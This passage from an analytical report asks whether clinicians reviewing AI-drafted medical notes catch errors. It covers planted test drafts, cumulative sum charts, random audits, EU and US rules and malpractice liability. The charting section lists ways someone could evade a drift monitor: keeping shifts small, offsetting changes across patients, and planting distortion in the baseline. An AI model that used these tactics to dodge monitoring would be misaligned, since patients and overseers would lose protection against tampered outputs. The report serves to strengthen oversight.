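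A hospital would need few planted drafts to measure its miss rate. If reviewers missed two thirds of 50 planted drafts, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. If one draft in 100 were planted, a department that reviews 1,000 drafts a week would have 50 results in five weeks. A clinician who reviews 100 a week would need almost a year, so the method suits departments better than individuals.

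Raising detection would take much more time. If 1% of real drafts had a serious error, and clinicians missed errors at the rates in the laboratory experiment on rare targets (30% when 1% of images contained a target, 16% when 10% did), they would miss three of the 10 errors in every 1,000 drafts. Adding 100 drafts with planted errors would raise the share of drafts with errors to 10% and reduce the real errors missed to 1.6. At a minute per draft, reviewing the added drafts would take about 70 minutes for each additional real error caught.

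Planted drafts might also lead clinicians to question more drafts that are sound. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a higher proportion of cancers in a reading list may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. Some shift might be welcome with AI drafts, and clinicians would also learn from planted drafts which errors they miss, which they seldom learn from ordinary work.

The main objection to planting errors in drafts is that one could reach a patient. An airport screener who misses a test image lets nothing dangerous onto a plane, but a false dose in a draft reply could harm a patient once a clinician sends it. At the miss rate in Biro's simulation, clinicians would approve about 667 of every 1,000 planted errors, and the software would have to block all of them before they reached patients. If it failed to block one in 1,000 of those approved errors, about two patients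 would receive a false reply for every 3,000 planted drafts.

Stopping the message may not be enough, because a doctor who has read a false result might phone the patient or change a prescription before pressing send, and a colleague might read the draft in the meantime. Using invented patients would be safer than altering drafts for real ones, but clinicians would recognise the invented patients more easily. The hospital would also be installing software designed to show its staff convincing errors, and someone could misuse that software.

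To test whether clinicians catch gradual distortion, a hospital would have to plant a series of drafts for an invented patient and make the original report available. This would also show whether clinicians ever open the original.

### Charting the whole stream

The measures so far check one draft at a time. To detect a shift across patients, a hospital needs to combine many small differences. A cumulative sum chart, which factories use to monitor production, does this with one line of arithmetic:

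S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here x(t) is how many standard deviations output t lies above its expected value. The chart subtracts a small allowance, k, each time so that ordinary variation tends to cancel out. With k = 0.5, scores of 1.0, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9 would take the total from zero to 0.5, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.5. None of these outputs is unusual on its own, but the total will keep rising if similar scores continue. A two-sided chart keeps a second total for outputs that fall below the expected value.

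Suppose a hospital's software recommends follow-up scans after six months on average for a certain group of patients, with a standard deviation of two months. For a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average wait for an alarm depends on the size of the shift:

| Lasting shift | In this example | Average number of outputs before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 465 (a false alarm) |
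| 0.1 standard deviations | 6.2 months | About 350 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 months | 139 |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 38 |
| 1 | 8 months | 10 |

The figures come from standard tables, except the one for 0.1, which comes from a common approximation. The same approximation, which adds 1.166 to h to give *b* = 6.166, confirms the two most important values. When the shift equals k, the average wait is *b*², or 38.0 outputs. With no shift, each side of the chart gives a false alarm every 2(e^*b* − *b* − 1) outputs, or about 938, so the two sides together give one about every 469.

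These are averages, so some alarms would take much longer. A hospital that expects shifts of half a standard deviation could use k = 0.25 and h of about 8.4 instead. By the same approximation, this would cut the average wait from 38 outputs to about 31 without changing the rate of false alarms.

The chart also detects slow drift. If the average interval grew by a hundredth of a standard deviation (about half a day) with each patient, no clinician could notice the difference between one recommendation and the next. Even without random variation, the chart would give an alarm by the 82nd output, when the average had reached about 7.6 months. Random variation would usually trigger the alarm sooner. This works only if the expected value stays fixed and the hospital doesn't keep recalculating it from recent outputs.

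A hospital could chart follow-up intervals, the share of drafts that recommend urgent care, the share of diagnoses described as "possible", or the number of symptoms in a note. All of these can change because the patients have changed, so an alarm is a reason to investigate and not proof of a fault. For follow-up intervals, the hospital could largely avoid this problem by charting the difference between each note's interval and the one in the patient's original report.

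Running more charts produces more false alarms. If a hospital ran 20 independent charts, one of them would give a false alarm about once every 23 outputs per chart. To reduce these alarms, the hospital would have to raise h, which would slow detection. The standard values also assume that scores are independent and normally distributed, but scan intervals cluster at three, six and 12 months, so a hospital would have to test its own limits on past data.

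Someone who knew about the chart could evade it. They could keep the shift small, since the chart takes almost as long to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations as it does to raise a false alarm. They could lengthen the interval by two standard deviations for one patient in 20, which also moves the average by 0.1. They could shorten other patients' intervals to keep the average steady, or distort something nobody charts. Anyone able to alter the software before the hospital set the expected value could make the distortion part of the baseline.

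### Auditing a random sample

Random audits are harder to evade, because nobody knows in advance which cases the hospital will check. A reviewer compares a signed note with the recording, the images or the first report. If a share *p* of notes contains a serious error, the chance that an audit of *n* notes catches at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that the reviewer recognises the error. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 notes and 95% for 300.

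Amoei and colleagues calculate that a hospital would need about 1,000 cases to expect ten serious events at a rate of 1%. They call this the minimum for detection and say a precise estimate of the error rate would need more. They recommend repeating the audit on samples from practice and after any major change to the model, because clinicians may learn to defer to the model, or its errors may shift to cases that clinicians also get wrong.

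In the earlier study, experts checked AI patient summaries at a pace of 12 minutes each. At that pace, a full audit of 300 notes would take 60 hours. A narrower audit could compare just one fact, such as the scan interval, in the first report and the latest note. If that took two minutes per patient, 300 patients would take ten hours, and the auditor would see the whole change from three months to 12 months in a single comparison.

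### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they would help clinicians or hospitals find errors in AI text.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost in clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated proofreading | Found errors in real reports, though its miss rate there is unknown | A second look at about one report in four |
| Judging first | A randomised trial and several experiments, showing partial protection at best | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per diagnosis, and far more for a full note |
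| Planted test cases | Measured misses in mammography, but untried with AI drafts at work | One extra draft per 100 to measure misses, ten per 100 to try to reduce them |
| Rules and an AI checker | Fewer errors in a simulation without clinicians | None in the simulation, but two in three blocks were unnecessary |
| Second human reader | Routine for some medical images, untested here for AI drafts | Up to double |
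| Random audits | Probability calculations and proposals | About 60 hours for 300 full notes, perhaps ten for a single fact |
| Cumulative sum charts | Well-established mathematics, no published results with AI drafts | Almost none until an alarm |

For gradual distortion, the ranking would be nearly reversed. Proofreading and judging first help a clinician assess the text on the screen, which may look sound. Charts and audits against the original source are the only measures in the table designed to compare outputs over time, and charts are the cheapest measure. A hospital could reasonably start with a few charts and a small monthly audit of scan intervals while it waits for better evidence on the other measures.

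## Should clinician review count as a safety barrier?

A hospital should count clinician review as a safety barrier only after measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch. A barrier here means a step that stops a known share of errors from reaching patients. EU and US rules mostly rely on a weaker condition, that a clinician can check the AI's output and overrule it.

### What EU law requires

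Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which generally include AI in medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override the output, stop the system, and "remain aware of" automation bias.

The law addresses the risk that human overseers will follow the machine, but it relies on awareness as the remedy, and AI training did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial. Article 14 also sets no maximum miss rate. Technical standards might eventually turn "effectively overseen" into a test that suppliers have to pass.

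The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. It requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

Article 26 separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short to trace gradual distortion. If the notes in the nodule example were spread over a year, the hospital could have deleted the log of the first changed letter before anyone signed the last note.

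Neither article applies to AI medical devices yet. The table shows the position in early December 2026, based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| AI literacy among staff | Since February 2025, but a July 2026 amendment reduced what organisations have to prove |
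| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | Since August 2026 for new systems |
| Oversight duties for AI medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The current oversight duties may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical AI from the high-risk requirements, although it could reinstate some of them later. The European Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep the proposal largely intact, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

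Device makers reasonably complain that they would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules, which could delay useful products. But in *Simplification or Back to Square One*, written for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Palmieri and Nolte point out that clinicians would still have to manage the AI's errors, with no guarantee that anyone had designed the system to help them. They add that ordinary instructions for medical devices contain little about automation bias or drift.

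### The US and the World Health Organization

In the US, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product depends partly on whether clinicians can review its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from medical device rules if it meets four criteria. One criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so a system that drafts reports from X-rays can't use the exemption. Another, described in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, requires that the software be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations.

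The criterion gives clinician review a great deal of legal weight without any evidence of how well such review works. It concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a product can meet it even if busy clinicians seldom look at the basis for its advice.

According to CITI Program, a US training provider, the FDA warns about automation bias in its January 2026 guidance and considers that software for urgent decisions generally fails the review criterion, because clinicians lack the time to check it. The same reasoning could apply to routine work, since a doctor with 40 portal messages to clear before lunch may have no more time for each one than a colleague has in an emergency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined which decisions are "time critical".

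The FDA has gone further for AI products that it does regulate, in a draft guidance from January 2025. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes the draft's recommendations on interface design and on testing how people use the software. Such tests could measure a miss rate before a product reaches hospitals, but the recommendations are not binding.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) says that the World Health Organization, the FDA and the EU all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. That overstates the EU and FDA rules described here, neither of which requires a clinician to approve every output. Article 14 requires that people can override the system, and the FDA's criterion requires that they can review the reasons for its outputs.

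### Clinicians as "final guarantors"

In a May 2026 essay in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue against relying on clinicians as a failsafe. They describe a doctor who does a thyroid ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and they could be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI was right.

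The doctor therefore has a reason to agree with the AI whether or not it is correct. The essay argues more broadly that caring for patients already stretches clinicians' time and attention to the limit, so they can't also reliably detect errors in complex software. Relying on them for this makes them "the final guarantors" of systems they didn't build and shifts responsibility away from developers. *Who's really in the loop* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, similarly describes human oversight as more symbolic than protective.

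The experiments support the claim about detection, but a check that catches only a third of errors may still be worth having if nobody mistakes it for a guarantee. Moving responsibility to developers would also leave nobody to catch some errors. A developer can test whether an AI scribe records doses accurately, but only someone who knows the patient can tell that she stopped taking the drug last week. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a legal article, similarly distinguishes checks that regulators or hospitals can carry out from those that depend on the clinician in the room.

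### The argument that human correction makes AI worse

In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues worry less about clinicians missing AI errors than about clinicians overruling correct AI answers. They predict that AI alone will do better than physicians, with or without AI, at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

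Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. One proposed reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

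Two of the four authors have a direct financial interest in autonomous medical AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, is a partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile response to the essay.

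These interests are a good reason to check the evidence, and the evidence about average accuracy holds up fairly well. The doctors who edited AMIE's diagnoses worsened more of them than they improved, and the physicians who used CORA, the dermatology system, would have scored higher by copying its every answer. The essay also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that language models remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests, in which researchers deliberately try to make them fail.

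### Average accuracy and protection from a compromised system

A reviewer can lower the average accuracy of a good AI system and still protect patients when someone has tampered with it. The CORA experiment allows a rough estimate of both effects. When CORA was right, the physicians' final answers were right in 577 of 644 decisions (89.6%). When it was wrong, they were right in 31 of 92 (33.7%). If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, accuracy after review is therefore

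0.896*a* + 0.337(1 − *a*).

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after physician review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | −8 points |
| 87.5% (CORA) | 83% | −5 points |
| 76% | 76% | None |
| 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| 20% | 45% | +25 points |

Only the CORA row comes from measurement. The others assume that physicians would accept and reject answers at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy. In practice, physicians would probably overrule a better system less often and catch fewer of its errors. They might catch more errors if tampering made the AI wrong on easy questions.

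The table supports the *JAMA* argument when the system performs well. It also shows why the same reviewers could provide valuable but incomplete protection if the system failed. The physicians scored 70.8% without AI, so they would do better without the system once its accuracy fell below about 66%.

Average accuracy doesn't justify reviewing every output when tampering is rare. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time normally and 20% of the time when compromised. By the same formula, review would raise overall accuracy only if the system were compromised more than about a quarter of the time.

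But average accuracy counts every error equally, although a missed emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary blood test. It also doesn't measure the reviewer's ability to raise an alarm. If a system suddenly gave wrong answers 80% of the time, clinicians would disagree with it so often that the hospital would probably switch it off, which would protect every later patient.

Clinicians can raise an alarm without correcting every output. If an AI system had proved better than its reviewers at some task, a hospital could let its answers stand in routine cases and have clinicians check a random sample against the original sources. This would prevent most of the accuracy loss from mistaken corrections, and clinicians would still be looking for faults.

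Clinicians' disagreement with the AI is much less likely to reveal gradual distortion, or an alteration that affects one uncommon cancer, because they would disagree only slightly more often than usual. The risk of a compromised system is a good reason to keep people involved, but it isn't evidence that ordinary review would detect the compromise.

### The case for physician judgement

Professional bodies reject care by AI alone. The American College of Physicians says AI "should not replace physician decision-making", and the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence". Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want to be "treated by an LLM" in an emergency department.

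Whyte's example doesn't quite answer the *JAMA* essay, which limits its claim to cognitive tasks and accepts that physical procedures still need people. The better argument is that accuracy scores leave out things a physician can do, such as examine the patient, notice that she is frightened, learn that she can't afford the drug, and explain the decision to her afterwards. Patients may also reasonably want an identifiable person to answer for their care.

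All of this supports having a physician responsible for the patient. It is weaker support for relying on that physician to catch errors, because being accountable for a note doesn't make a wrong dose easier to see.

According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that review can work under four conditions: clinicians must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice.

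Hospitals could use this list of conditions to find obvious weaknesses. The doctors who reviewed AMIE's consultations, for example, had the authority to reject its plan but couldn't call the patient or order a test. The physicians in Qazi's study largely met all four conditions, and flawed advice still misled them, so a hospital that met all four would still have to measure how many errors its clinicians caught.

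### Why liability falls on the person who signs

Clinicians can be liable for errors they had little chance of catching. Suppose a doctor signs 100 AI drafts a week for 48 weeks, 1% of the drafts contain a serious error, and the doctor misses two thirds of these errors, as physicians did in Biro's simulation. The doctor would sign about 32 drafts with serious errors a year. Most might never lead to a claim, but the doctor could be liable for any that did.

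A malpractice case usually depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care. In a mock trial described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), jurors learned that radiologists must use "the level of care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists". A doctor could argue that most careful colleagues would have missed the same error. But jurors would see that error on its own, after it had harmed someone, while the doctor saw it among hundreds of sound drafts, so they might doubt that a competent person could overlook it.

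Bernstein and colleagues' mock trial tested whether the order of reading affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The radiologist missed bleeding on the brain scan, although an AI system had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleed and caused permanent brain damage.

Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist had first interpreted the scan without AI, then looked again with the AI's result and reached the same conclusion. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read version. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33), so the order probably mattered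 to these participants.

Why the second read mattered is less clear. The participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists* suggests that jurors may see a single read as passive deference to the AI, but that doesn't fit this case, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's warning.

The patient suffered the same harm in both versions of the case, and the radiologist who looked twice still missed the bleed. A hospital that adopts double reads could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk without reducing their errors. Real verdicts might differ, because the participants read a short written case online and didn't deliberate as a jury would. Bernstein's team expects a first read without AI to limit anchoring and automation bias, but that first read gave little protection in Pesapane's mammography experiment.

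Fear of liability could also make review less effective. According to AJMC, earlier research found that jurors blamed radiologists less for a wrong reading when the AI had made the same mistake. In the new study, most participants blamed a radiologist who had overridden a correct flag after a single read. So a doctor who wants to avoid blame has some reason to agree with the AI whether or not it flags a problem. This incentive discourages doctors from catching the AI's mistakes, which would be especially dangerous if someone had altered the system.

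### What a hospital should measure first

Before a hospital counts clinician review as a safety barrier, it needs to know how often reviewers miss errors under ordinary conditions. A test of this should keep the usual workload and time limits, include errors about as rarely as they occur in practice, and give reviewers no warning that a particular draft may be faulty.

The hospital can then compare the result with the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose 10 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the hospital will tolerate one such error per 1,000 drafts reaching patients. Its reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors. If they caught only a third, the hospital would need software that made no more than 1.5 serious errors per 1,000 drafts to meet its limit.

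Showing that reviewers are this reliable takes a moderate number of tests. If they caught all of 29 planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that their miss rate for that kind of error was below 10%, because reviewers who missed 10% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%). To show with the same confidence that the miss rate was below 5%, they would have to catch all of 59 planted errors. Reviewers who missed two thirds of errors would have only a 4% chance of catching all of the first three.

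The hospital would need separate results for wrong doses, omissions, overconfident diagnoses and other important kinds of error, because a manipulator could exploit whichever kind reviewers miss most. It should also count how often reviewers make good drafts worse, and repeat the tests after major software updates.

None of these results would show whether reviewers catch gradual distortion. Until a hospital has tested that separately with a planted series of small changes, it should plan as if review stops none of the distortion.
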